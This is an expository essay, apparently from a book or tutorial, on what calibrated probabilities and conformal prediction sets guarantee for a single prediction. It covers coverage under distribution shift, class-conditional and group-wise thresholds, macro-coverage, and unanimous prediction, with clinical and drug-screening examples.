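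A patient belongs to several groups at once, and a model's accuracy may differ between them. Suppose a model is right about 95% of all patients, 88% of those over 80, and six of the eight over 80 who also have kidney disease. For an 85-year-old woman with kidney disease, the last group is the most relevant, but with only eight patients, the model's true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The figure for all patients is much more precise, but most of those patients are unlike her.

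Knowing how the model works can help her doctor choose between these groups. If the model relies on a blood value that kidney disease distorts, the small group deserves more weight than its size alone would justify. If the disease affects neither the features the model uses nor how those features relate to the outcome, the larger group of patients over 80 is probably a better guide. To choose, the doctor needs to know more than how often the model has been right, but she doesn't need to follow the whole calculation.

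She can also test the model on this patient. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for changed inputs. If changing a blood value by less than the laboratory's margin of error changes the diagnosis, she has a reason to doubt that diagnosis, however good the model's record is. An unchanged diagnosis removes that doubt, but the model could still be consistently wrong about patients like hers.

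## What does a statistical guarantee say about a single prediction?

A doctor reading a model's diagnosis wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Developers can provide a probability for each diagnosis, or an error rate for a set of possible diagnoses. Both numbers have exact meanings, but they describe groups of patients rather than the one she is treating.

### Calibrated probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Let *p*(*X*) be the risk that a model states for a person with features *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if she is ill and 0 if she is healthy. Calibration means that

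$$\Pr\big(Y = 1 \mid p(X) = v\big) = v \quad \text{for every stated risk } v$$

The clinic in the earlier example screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A forecaster who tells everyone that their risk is 1% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the clinic decide whom to examine. Another forecaster gives a risk of 20% to 400 people, 80 of whom are ill, and about 0.2% to the other 9,600, 20 of whom are ill. She is calibrated too, and the clinic could find 80 of the 100 ill people by examining only those 400 people.

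Developers can often repair badly calibrated scores after training by replacing each score with the frequency at which past predictions with that score were correct. But if a model is more confident in some of its wrong answers than in its right ones, this correction may leave the answers in the same order. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, concludes that calibration alone cannot fix such ranking errors.

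### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a set of candidate classes. It guarantees a minimum coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true class. The version that people use most, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and make no further changes to it.
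2. Choose a score that measures how badly a class fits an input.
3. Take *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each case's true class.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply 1 − α by *n* + 1, round up to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible class. The prediction set contains each class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

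In symbols, with *s*<sub>(*k*)</sub> for the *k*-th smallest calibration score,

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil, \qquad C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le s_{(k)} \,\}$$

*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (Melki, Bombrun and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a machine that decides where to spray weedkiller. One score it describes is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the class.

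With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.78, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.22 to enter the set. Inception gave the guitar photograph 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The prediction set would contain both kinds of guitar, including the correct class, "acoustic guitar", which the classifier ranked second. If a photograph had 0.97 for one class, its set would contain only that class. If no class reached 0.22, the set would be empty and therefore wrong.

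### Why the true class is in the set 90% of the time

We don't yet know the score of the new case's true class, but we can reason about where it would rank if we added it to the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 cases come from the same source in no particular order, the new case has "no special status" (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025), so its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. If there are no ties, the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is exactly 90%.

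If the true class's score is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it. It is therefore no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the true class. If it is among the ten largest, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the set misses the true class.

For other numbers of cases, rounding up makes the coverage slightly higher than the target. If no scores are tied, the excess is at most 1/(*n* + 1), as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. With 100 calibration cases, for example, the threshold is the 91st smallest score and the coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%. With fewer than nine cases, *k* is larger than *n*, so guaranteeing 90% requires putting every class in every set.

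This argument uses only ranks, so it works for any classifier. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly. A bad model produces large sets. A procedure can even reach 90% coverage without any data, by listing every class nine times out of ten and no class the tenth time. That procedure is as useless as the forecaster who gives everyone the average risk, so a coverage figure means little unless we also know how large the sets are.

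The calibration cases must be new to the model. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so a threshold based on training cases would be too low and the sets would miss the true class too often. Using the same calibration cases to choose between two models and to set the threshold also voids the guarantee. Full conformal prediction, an older version, doesn't need separate calibration cases but requires retraining the model for every candidate class of every new case.

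### Exchangeability and distribution shift

The ranking argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Cards in a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because an ace on top makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

This assumption is easy to break by accident. Users of Pl@ntNet, a service that identifies plants from photographs, often submit several pictures of the same plant. In *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) point out that simply combining the classifier's outputs for these pictures before applying conformal prediction means the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. In this setting, the prediction sets became too large to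 be practical.

Distribution shift can also make the sets miss the true diagnosis too often. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at 0.78 in spring, and by autumn staff are entering blood results later, so the model often runs without them. If the true diagnosis now scores above 0.78 for 25% of patients instead of 10%, coverage falls from 90% to 75%. The doctor gets no warning from the procedure, and the sets are still labelled "90%". *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) states that the guarantee is lost when exchangeability fails.

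If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it may be able to restore the guarantee. Suppose patients over 80 have become twice as common relative to the others, but patients with the same features still have the same chances of each diagnosis. The hospital can then give calibration cases from patients over 80 twice the weight when it computes the threshold. If the change is unknown, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how the hospital can give more weight to the cases it trusts most, such as recent ones. This can bring the coverage closer to 90%, but how close depends on how different the new patients are.

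### What the 90% refers to

Even without shift, the 90% is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Suppose many hospitals use the same model and see the same kind of patients. Each draws its own 99 calibration cases, computes its threshold and then sees one new patient. In 90% of the hospitals, the new patient's prediction set contains the true diagnosis.

A real hospital draws its calibration set once and uses the threshold for everyone. Some hospitals happen to draw easy cases and end up with a threshold that is too low. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, a hospital's coverage over all its future patients follows a known distribution:

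$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\; \alpha(n+1)\big) = \mathrm{Beta}(90, 10)$$

Across hospitals that each calibrate with 99 cases, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. About 46% of hospitals would have coverage below 90%, and about 6% would have coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point. A hospital with only 99 cases can instead use the 95th smallest score as its threshold. This stricter rule reduces the risk of coverage below 90% from 46% to about 2.5%, but makes the prediction sets larger.

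For any one hospital, the coverage is still an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions about a drug's effect have 95% coverage. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. If 4% of patients are under 25, for example, 99% coverage for everyone else is enough. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) reports a milder version of this problem in an experiment with a spam filter and a target error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, the prediction sets missed the true class for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of those with many.

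Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, which is right for 430 of them. The other 500 get larger sets, which contain the right diagnosis for 470. The overall coverage is 90%, but a doctor who sees a single diagnosis should expect it to be right only 86% of the time.

### Coverage for every patient

A doctor would rather have 90% coverage for each combination of features that a patient might have:

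$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Vovk, using ideas from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that if the features vary continuously, as a precisely measured blood value does, no useful procedure can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A short proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues goes roughly as follows.

Suppose a procedure guaranteed 90% coverage for every patient in every population. We could then choose any patient and any diagnosis on the model's list, even one as implausible for her as malaria, and construct a second population that is like the real one except that one case in a million is an exact copy of her with malaria. With continuous features, the chance that anyone else matches her exactly is zero, so everyone in the second population with her exact features has malaria. The procedure must therefore include malaria in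 her prediction set at least 90% of the time in that population.

But a set of 99 calibration cases from the second population will contain a copy of her less than once in 10,000 tries. Without a copy, the set is just like 99 cases from the real population. The procedure's output depends only on the data, so it must include malaria for the real patient almost 90% of the time too. We can make the copies as rare as we like, so it must include malaria for her the full 90% of the time.

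The same argument works for every diagnosis, so each one must be in her set with a probability of at least 90%. If the model chooses among ten diagnoses, the set must contain at least nine on average. That is no better than listing all ten 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. This holds even when the real population is ordinary, because a guarantee without assumptions must also hold for the strange population. Günther and colleagues used a similar trick against explanations when they changed a function close to one patient, where there were no other cases.

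Estimating the patient's own risk runs into the same difficulty. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions impossibility results for the average and the median outcome of people with given features. Suppose every patient's true risk is 10%. A theorem in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book implies that a hospital can't reliably guarantee that its estimates are off by less than nine percentage points on average if it assumes nothing about how risk depends on continuous features. This holds no matter how many patients it has data on.

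Every way around the impossibility requires giving something up. If the model uses only sex and age band, many calibration cases will match each new patient, and the hospital can compute a separate threshold for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features, however, produce 1,024 combinations, each of which needs at least nine calibration cases.

The hospital can also assume, for instance, that patients with nearly the same features have nearly the same risks, which would rule out the copy with malaria. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes a method by Lei and Wasserman that guarantees coverage within local regions without assumptions. Under mild conditions on the data, its coverage for each individual also approaches the target level as the number of cases grows. This is a reasonable aim for a large hospital, but with a limited number of cases the method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage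 for any particular patient.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require 90% coverage only for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use sets with 99% coverage overall. These miss 1% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group of the minimum size, they are only a tenth of that group. Such sets are much larger than ordinary 90% sets, but Barber and colleagues proved that, for predictions of a number such as blood pressure, no method that achieves 90% coverage for every group of at least that size can do essentially better. These groups include arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common, though, and a patient has little reason to care about those.

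### One patient, many groups

To narrow the requirement, someone has to decide which groups matter. The first forecaster at the clinic may give a woman a 1% risk of illness, while the second gives her 20%. Both numbers are correct, because 1% of all visitors are ill and so are 20% of the 400 people the second forecaster rates highest. The woman belongs to both groups and to many others, such as women and people over 80, each with its own rate. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use for her the reference-class problem.

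Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. For a woman over 80, that means using the rate among women over 80 if the data include enough of them. If they don't, we have to choose between the rate for women and the rate for people over 80, and his rule doesn't settle the choice because neither group is part of the other. These two rates also don't determine the rate for women over 80. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 people over 80, with 20 people in both groups, and the prediction sets miss ten people in each group. Both groups have 90% coverage. But if the same ten people are missed in both groups, coverage for women over 80 is only 50%.

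So the choice of group depends partly on judgement, as it did for the 85-year-old woman with kidney disease. A more modest aim is to make the guarantee hold in many of a patient's groups at once, so that the choice matters less.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

For groups that don't overlap, such as age bands, the hospital can run split conformal prediction separately in each group. It can also treat the true classes as groups, which gives a class-conditional guarantee. Vovk advises keeping the typical group at about 100 cases or more.

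Groups can overlap. For example, a woman over 80 has one threshold as a woman and another as a person over 80. The simplest solution, which Barber and colleagues used, is to give her the larger of the two prediction sets. Each group then has at least 90% coverage, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, instead fit all the thresholds together. In the simplest case, each group *G* has a number β<sub>*G*</sub>, and a person's threshold θ is the sum of the numbers of the groups she belongs to. A program chooses these numbers to minimise the total loss over the calibration cases. For 90% coverage, the loss for a case with score *s* is

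$$\ell(\theta, s) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(s-\theta) & \text{if } s \ge \theta \\ 0.1\,(\theta - s) & \text{if } s < \theta \end{cases}$$

A threshold that is too low therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose a group has 100 calibration cases and 15 of them score above their thresholds. Raising the group's number by a tiny amount *t* lowers the loss by 0.9*t* on each of these 15 and raises it by 0.1*t* on each of the other 85. The total loss falls by 13.5*t* − 8.5*t* = 5*t*, so the program hasn't reached the minimum. If ten cases score above their thresholds, the decrease and the increase are both 9*t*. At the minimum, this balance holds in every group at once, however the groups overlap.

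For new patients, the coverage in each group is close to, but not exactly, 90%. The error shrinks with the square root of the average number of calibration cases per group, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Bairaktari and colleagues point out that a lower bound Areces and colleagues proved in 2024 implies that no method can improve on this rate in general. Bairaktari and colleagues' method also lets groups depend on the true class and lets membership be probabilistic, which helps when the data don't record a characteristic such as race but allow an estimate of it. They tested the method on predicting income and detecting toxic comments, and report that its coverage within groups was consistently closest to the target.

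Mathematically, these methods replace coverage for every *x* with a condition on weighted averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[h(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0$$

If *h* is 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that coverage among women is exactly 1 − α. Requiring it for every *h* would again amount to requiring coverage for every patient, so in practice one requires it only for a chosen family of functions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such conditions as a partial way around the impossibility result.

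Multicalibration applies the same idea to probabilities. It requires calibration within every group on a list, up to a small error:

$$\Pr\big(Y = 1 \mid p(X) = v,\; X \in G\big) \approx v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and every listed } G$$

The forecaster who gives everyone 1% fails this test if the list includes visitors over 80 and 5% of them are ill. To repair a model, developers look for people in a listed group who were given the same risk but whose observed rate of illness is clearly different. They replace the stated risk with the observed rate for that set of people, then search again. If these people make up a share *m* of the population and the gap between stated risk and observed rate is *g*, the correction lowers the average squared error by *mg*². The squared error can't fall below zero, so developers who correct only gaps and groups above a certain size eventually run out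 of corrections.

Multicalibration and overlapping guarantees reduce the reference-class problem but don't solve it. A woman over 80 gets a set with about 90% coverage among women and about 90% among people over 80, but women over 80 have their own guarantee only if that group is also listed. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, give 59,049 possible groups, many with hardly any calibration cases. If an uncommon kidney disease isn't on the list, the sets can miss the true diagnosis for most patients who have it, even while every listed group has 90% coverage.

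## Can every class have its own guarantee?

Suppose the clinic that screens 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, uses conformal prediction with a target of 95%. Its prediction sets may then miss the true class for 500 people on average. The clinic could meet this target even if the sets left out "ill" for all 100 ill people and "healthy" for 400 healthy people.

This can happen even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster at the clinic gives a risk of 20% to 400 people, 80 of them ill, and about 0.2% to everyone else. Each class's score is one minus its probability. The true class therefore scores about 0.002 for the 9,580 healthy people at low risk, 0.2 for the 320 healthy people at high risk, and at least 0.8 for everyone who is ill. Because 95.8% of people have the lowest score, the threshold will almost always be that score if the calibration set is large. The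 9,600 people at low risk then get a set containing only "healthy", and the 400 at high risk get an empty set. Coverage is 95.8%, but no one's set includes "ill".

### One threshold per class

A class-conditional guarantee prevents this by requiring the target coverage among the people who truly belong to each class:

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } y$$

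To give every class its own guarantee, the clinic divides the calibration cases by their true class and computes a separate threshold from each class's scores. A new person's prediction set then contains every class whose score for that person is no higher than the class's threshold.

The clinic doesn't need to know whether the new person is ill. If she is, her score for "ill" is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of the ill people in the calibration set, so the earlier ranking argument works within the class. Her score for "healthy" may add "healthy" to her set, but it can't remove "ill".

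Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, note that this guarantee needs exchangeability only within each class. It therefore still holds under one common kind of distribution shift, a change in how common each class is. If the disease becomes three times as common in winter, but ill people and healthy people otherwise look the same, the guarantee for each class stays at 95%. But it is an average over the class, so it can fail for a small group of ill people, such as those at an early stage of the disease.

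Separate thresholds also can't supply information that the model lacks. Of the forecaster's 100 ill people, 80 have a score of 0.8 for "ill" and 20 have a score of 0.998. Covering 95% of them requires a threshold of 0.998, which puts "ill" in all 10,000 sets. The 9,600 people at low risk now get both classes, so the clinic can't clear anyone. If the clinic lowered its target for ill people to 75%, their threshold would fall to 0.8 and the 9,600 would get only "healthy", but 20 of them would be ill. The clinic needs a better model to clear low-risk people while missing fewer who are ill.

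### The true class and the verdict

With a 95% guarantee for each class, at most 5 of the 100 ill people have "ill" left out of their sets on average, and at most 495 of the 9,900 healthy people have "healthy" left out. Suppose both numbers reach their limits and every set contains exactly one class, which we can call the verdict. Then 95 ill people and 495 healthy people get the verdict "ill", and

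$$\Pr(\text{healthy} \mid \text{verdict "ill"}) = \frac{495}{495+95} \approx 84\%$$

The clinic has kept both promises, yet its "ill" verdict is wrong about five times in six. Its "healthy" verdict is wrong for 5 of 9,410 people, or about one in 1,900.

The guarantee covers people who are ill, but a patient who has just received her result knows only the verdict, not whether she is ill. To work out how likely the verdict is to be right, she also needs to know how common the disease is. She can't learn that from the guarantee, because it holds however common the disease is.

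The same gap appeared when Melki and colleagues used separate thresholds in their weed-spraying system, which sprayed wherever the prediction set contained "weed". It met its target of hitting 90% of the weeds, but only 63% of the images that triggered spraying showed a weed. The researchers then tried it on ten new farms. On one, it hit 94% of the weeds, but only 32% of what it sprayed was weed. On another, it hit only 78% of the weeds, which they attribute to differences between that farm's images and the calibration images. A farmer may be willing to waste some weedkiller to catch most weeds. The clinic can likewise accept false alarms if "ill" leads to a second test, but not if it leads straight to surgery.

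### What happens on real data

Drug researchers use models to decide which chemical compounds to test in the laboratory. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, tried both kinds of threshold on four collections of compounds, each with two classes and a 90% target:

| What the model predicts | Share of compounds in the rarer class | Coverage of the rarer class, one shared threshold | Coverage of the rarer class, one threshold per class | Average set size, shared → per class |
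|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a certain enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Enters the brain from the blood | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response in cells | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Failed clinical trials as toxic | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

The figures in the last row are imprecise because each test included only about 28 toxic compounds, but the pattern is clear. So is the drawback of the repair. With two classes, an average set size of 1.75 means that at least three-quarters of the sets contained both, and a chemist learns nothing from such a set.

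The usual summary figures did not show the problem. When predicting whether compounds enter the brain, the model with a shared threshold gave a single answer for 95% of compounds, and 89.7% of those answers were correct. In the rarer class, it gave a single answer for 84% of compounds, and only 58.4% of those answers were correct. Two other kinds of model, including a neural network that uses the molecule's structure as input, had the same problem.

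Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the pattern with some simple bookkeeping. If overall coverage is exactly on target, any surplus in the common class must be balanced by a shortfall in the rare one:

$$(1-\alpha) - \mathrm{cov}_{\text{rare}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{common}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}}\,\big(\mathrm{cov}_{\text{common}} - (1-\alpha)\big)$$

Here π is each class's share of the cases. At the clinic, healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1. If 9,500 of the 9,900 healthy people are covered, their coverage is 95.96%, a surplus of less than one percentage point over the 95% target. The shortfall among the ill is 99 times that surplus, or 95 points, so their coverage is zero.

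The common class gets the surplus usually because it is easier for the model to classify, having appeared more often in the training data. Classes can also differ in difficulty when they are about equally common. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied a shared threshold with a 90% target to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes of roughly similar size. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

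A larger comparison suggests that the chemical results are typical of unbalanced data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) used 15 data sets on subjects such as loan defaults, fraud and truck breakdowns. With a 90% target, average coverage of the rarer class was 30.5% with a shared threshold and 92.2% with a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds also raised the share of cases that did not get exactly one answer, and so would need human review, from 12.5% to 38.3%.

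### How many cases each class needs

For a 95% guarantee, each class needs at least 19 calibration cases. With only 18, the procedure would have to use the 19th smallest score (0.95 × 19, rounded up), which doesn't exist. In general, the minimum is 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed error rate. Fermanian and colleagues note that a class with fewer cases goes into every prediction set. The guarantee still holds, but only because the procedure never rules the class out. At the clinic, 1% of visitors are ill, so finding 19 ill people means screening about 1,900. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, it would mean screening about 190,000.

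Nineteen cases are enough for the guarantee but not for much confidence in any particular threshold. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. With exactly 19 cases, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If there are no ties, the resulting true coverage of the class follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, so

$$\Pr(\text{true coverage} < c) = c^{19}$$

This probability is 5% when *c* is about 0.854. So about 5% of calibrations yield a true coverage below 85%, and about 38% yield less than the promised 95%. If a model has 1,000 classes with 19 cases each, we should expect about 50 of them to have coverage below 85%, and we can't tell which ones from the calibration data.

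A clinic that wants to be 95% confident that its own threshold achieves at least 95% coverage needs more cases. If it uses the largest of *n* scores as the threshold, the chance that true coverage is below 95% is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. The same calculation applies to any error rate. A model that is wrong about 5% of ill people has a 4.9% chance of getting 59 of them all right, so 59 cases without an error are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. The clinic would have to screen about 5,900 people to find 59 who are ill. If the model makes one error, the clinic needs 93 cases.

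Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, encountered this limit with 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted whether the Court had found a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, as it had in 89.8% of the cases. If the system was confident enough, it decided the case automatically, and otherwise it passed the case to a lawyer. Saka set a separate confidence threshold for each predicted outcome, which is closer to what a user wants than a guarantee for each true class. The thresholds were meant to keep automatic decisions at least 95% accurate, with at most a 5% risk of falling short.

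Saka repeated the experiment with 200 random divisions of the cases into a calibration half and a test half. Accuracy fell below the floor in 1.5% of the divisions for the majority class, "breach", and in 46% for "no breach". Average accuracy across all automatic decisions was 96.8%, which would have hidden the failure. Each calibration half contained only about 50 cases without a breach, fewer than the 59 needed even if the system predicted every one correctly, so no threshold for that class would have passed a strict test. Saka reports the failure and recommends either collecting more cases or setting a lower floor for the minority class.

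### Borrowing cases from other classes

When a class has too few cases, one remedy is to pool it with similar classes. Ding and colleagues use part of the calibration set to summarise each class's score distribution, and cluster classes with similar distributions. They then use the rest to compute one threshold per cluster.

A test on ImageNet used a 90% target and an average of 20 calibration cases per class. With a shared threshold, a class's coverage differed from 90% by an average of 5.2 percentage points, and the sets averaged 1.9 classes. Separate thresholds were no better, at 5.4 points, because they were erratic with so few cases, and their sets averaged 23 classes. Clustering reduced the difference to 3.9 points, with sets averaging 2.7 classes. With 75 cases per class, separate thresholds and clustering were equally close to the target, but clustering still gave smaller sets.

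Clustering guarantees coverage only on average within each cluster, not for each class, so high coverage in an easy class can again make up for low coverage in a hard one. Ding and colleagues prove that if the score distributions within a cluster never differ by more than ε, every class in it has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. But the clinic can't know ε without plenty of cases from each class, and then it wouldn't need clusters. The rarest classes don't get even this weaker guarantee, because a class with too few cases to be placed in a cluster gets the threshold calculated from all classes together, which already failed rare classes. Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100 cases, and a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than ten.

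Rank-based methods are designed to make the sets smaller while keeping the guarantee for each class. To be included, a class must pass its own threshold and also rank high enough by the model's estimated probability, which removes many implausible candidates. However, *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) points out that these methods still calculate the limits for each class from that class's own cases, so they are of little use when those cases are scarce.

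Liu and colleagues designed a method for long-tailed data, in which a few classes are common and most are rare. It worsens the score of a common class whenever the model ranks that class low, so fewer sets include common classes. Keeping overall coverage on target then requires a looser shared threshold, which includes rare classes in more sets. On one long-tailed version of ImageNet, the method cut the gap in coverage between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 points and made the sets slightly smaller.

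The method guarantees only the overall average. Liu and colleagues also prove that at some setting, the method makes the gap no wider than the standard method does. A setting that switches the penalty off would satisfy that too, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. A refined version aimed at individual classes reduced their average distance from the target from 19.0 to 15.9 points, but many classes were still far from it.

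Some classes have no calibration cases. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates thresholds for them from descriptions of the classes. The method uses classes with more data to learn how to predict, from a class's description, how far its threshold lies from the shared one. It then applies this to the classes without data. The result may well be a better guess than the shared threshold, but the guarantee again covers only the overall average.

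### Counting every class equally

Another compromise changes the average itself. Macro-coverage is the average of the coverages of the *K* classes, with each class counting equally however rare it is:

$$\mathrm{MacroCov}(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big)$$

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) showed how to guarantee macro-coverage in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*. They give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among the class's calibration cases, so a case from a rare class counts for more. They then choose one threshold for all classes, high enough that the cases scoring at or below it make up the target share of the total weight plus a small correction, equal to the largest weight of any single case. With 330 classes, the correction is at most 1/330, or 0.3 percentage points, even if some classes have only one case.

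Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 330 plant species, the most common of which had about 100 times as many photographs as the rarest. With a 95% target, separate thresholds produced sets averaging 263 species, which are too large to help someone identify a plant. The macro-coverage method produced sets averaging 4.4 species, using a score that adjusts the model's probabilities for how common each species is.

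In exchange, no single species has a strong guarantee. An average of 95% over 330 species allows 16 of them to have no coverage, as long as coverage of the others is high enough. The protection is much better when there are few classes. At the clinic, a macro-coverage of 95% means that at least 90% of ill people are covered, since coverage among healthy people can't exceed 100%. With *K* classes and a macro-coverage of 1 − α, the worst-off class has a coverage of at least 1 − *K*α. At a 95% target, this lower bound falls to zero when there are 20 classes.

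Users can also give some classes more weight than others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues counted the 33 rarest species ten times as heavily as the rest. On this weighted average, an ordinary shared threshold with a 90% target reached 65.6%, while their method reached 90.1%. Someone has to choose the weights, but the ordinary guarantee also weights classes, in proportion to how common they are.

### Training for the worst-off class

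All these methods leave the model as it is and change only the prediction sets. Developers can also train a model to do as well as possible on whichever class it handles worst:

$$\min_f \max_y \; \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n<sub>y</sub>* is the number of training cases in class *y*. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, so at the clinic it would favour a model that classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong for only 1% of people. That model misclassifies every ill person, so its worst-class error rate is 100%. A model that classifies the forecaster's 400 high-risk people as ill is wrong for 20% of ill people and 3.2% of healthy people. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, more than three times that of the first model, but its worst-class error rate is only 20%. The same approach works for groups such as women over 80, if the training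 data record who belongs to them.

Such training can lower the error rate of the worst-off class, but it doesn't guarantee that rate. The formula uses training cases, and a flexible model can memorise the few that come from a rare class. A model that classifies all 20 ill people in its training data correctly may still misclassify half of the next 20. To find out, the clinic needs to test the model on ill people who weren't in the training data, and it still needs 59 cases without an error, however the developers trained the model.

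A model that recognises rare classes better needs smaller prediction sets to reach the same coverage, so training and calibration work well together. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) train a model with a separate penalty for each class whose prediction sets are too large, and raise the penalty for classes whose sets stay too large. On images with very uneven class sizes, this gave rare classes smaller sets and higher coverage than earlier training methods. The guarantee still came from calibrating the finished model on separate cases.

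Calibration also uses up rare cases that are needed for training. If the clinic has records of 100 ill people and sets aside 59 to certify the error rate, only 41 are left for training. A model trained on so few is more likely to make a mistake among the 59, and a single mistake voids the certificate.

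## Can a model answer only when it is certain to be right?

Testing a model on more cases can lower the certified limit on its error rate, but no number of correct answers brings that limit to zero. To guarantee that the next answer won't be wrong, developers need a different kind of argument. They also have to let the model abstain by answering "don't know" and passing the case to someone else.

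### The unanimity principle

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a system of this kind to turn questions about US geography into database queries. In the simplest version, each word contributes some symbols to the query, or none, and the query is the collection of all these symbols. Suppose there are three training examples:

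| Question | Query |
|---|---|
| area of Iowa | AREA, IA |
| cities in Ohio | CITY, OH |
| cities in Iowa | CITY, IA |

The data don't specify which word contributes which symbol. The system can infer that "Iowa" contributes IA and "Ohio" contributes OH, because swapping one word for the other swaps those symbols. But AREA could come from "area" or "of", and CITY from "cities" or "in", so exactly four assignments of symbols to words fit the data.

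For the new question "area of Ohio", all four assignments give AREA and OH, so the system returns that query. For "area in Ohio", they give four different queries, so it answers "don't know". This is the unanimity principle: keep every model in a chosen family that is consistent with the training data, and answer only if they all agree. The proof that every answer is correct takes four steps:

1. Assume that the true rule belongs to the family and that the training answers are correct.
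2. The true rule then fits the training data, so it is one of the models we keep.
3. If all the models we keep give the same answer to a new question, the true rule gives that answer too.
4. So the answer is correct.

The proof doesn't require the training examples to be numerous or typical. Someone who deliberately picks unhelpful examples can make the system abstain more often, but can't make it give a wrong answer. No method with this guarantee could answer more often, because whenever the system abstains, at least two models that fit the training examples give different answers. Either model could be the true rule, so any guess might be wrong.

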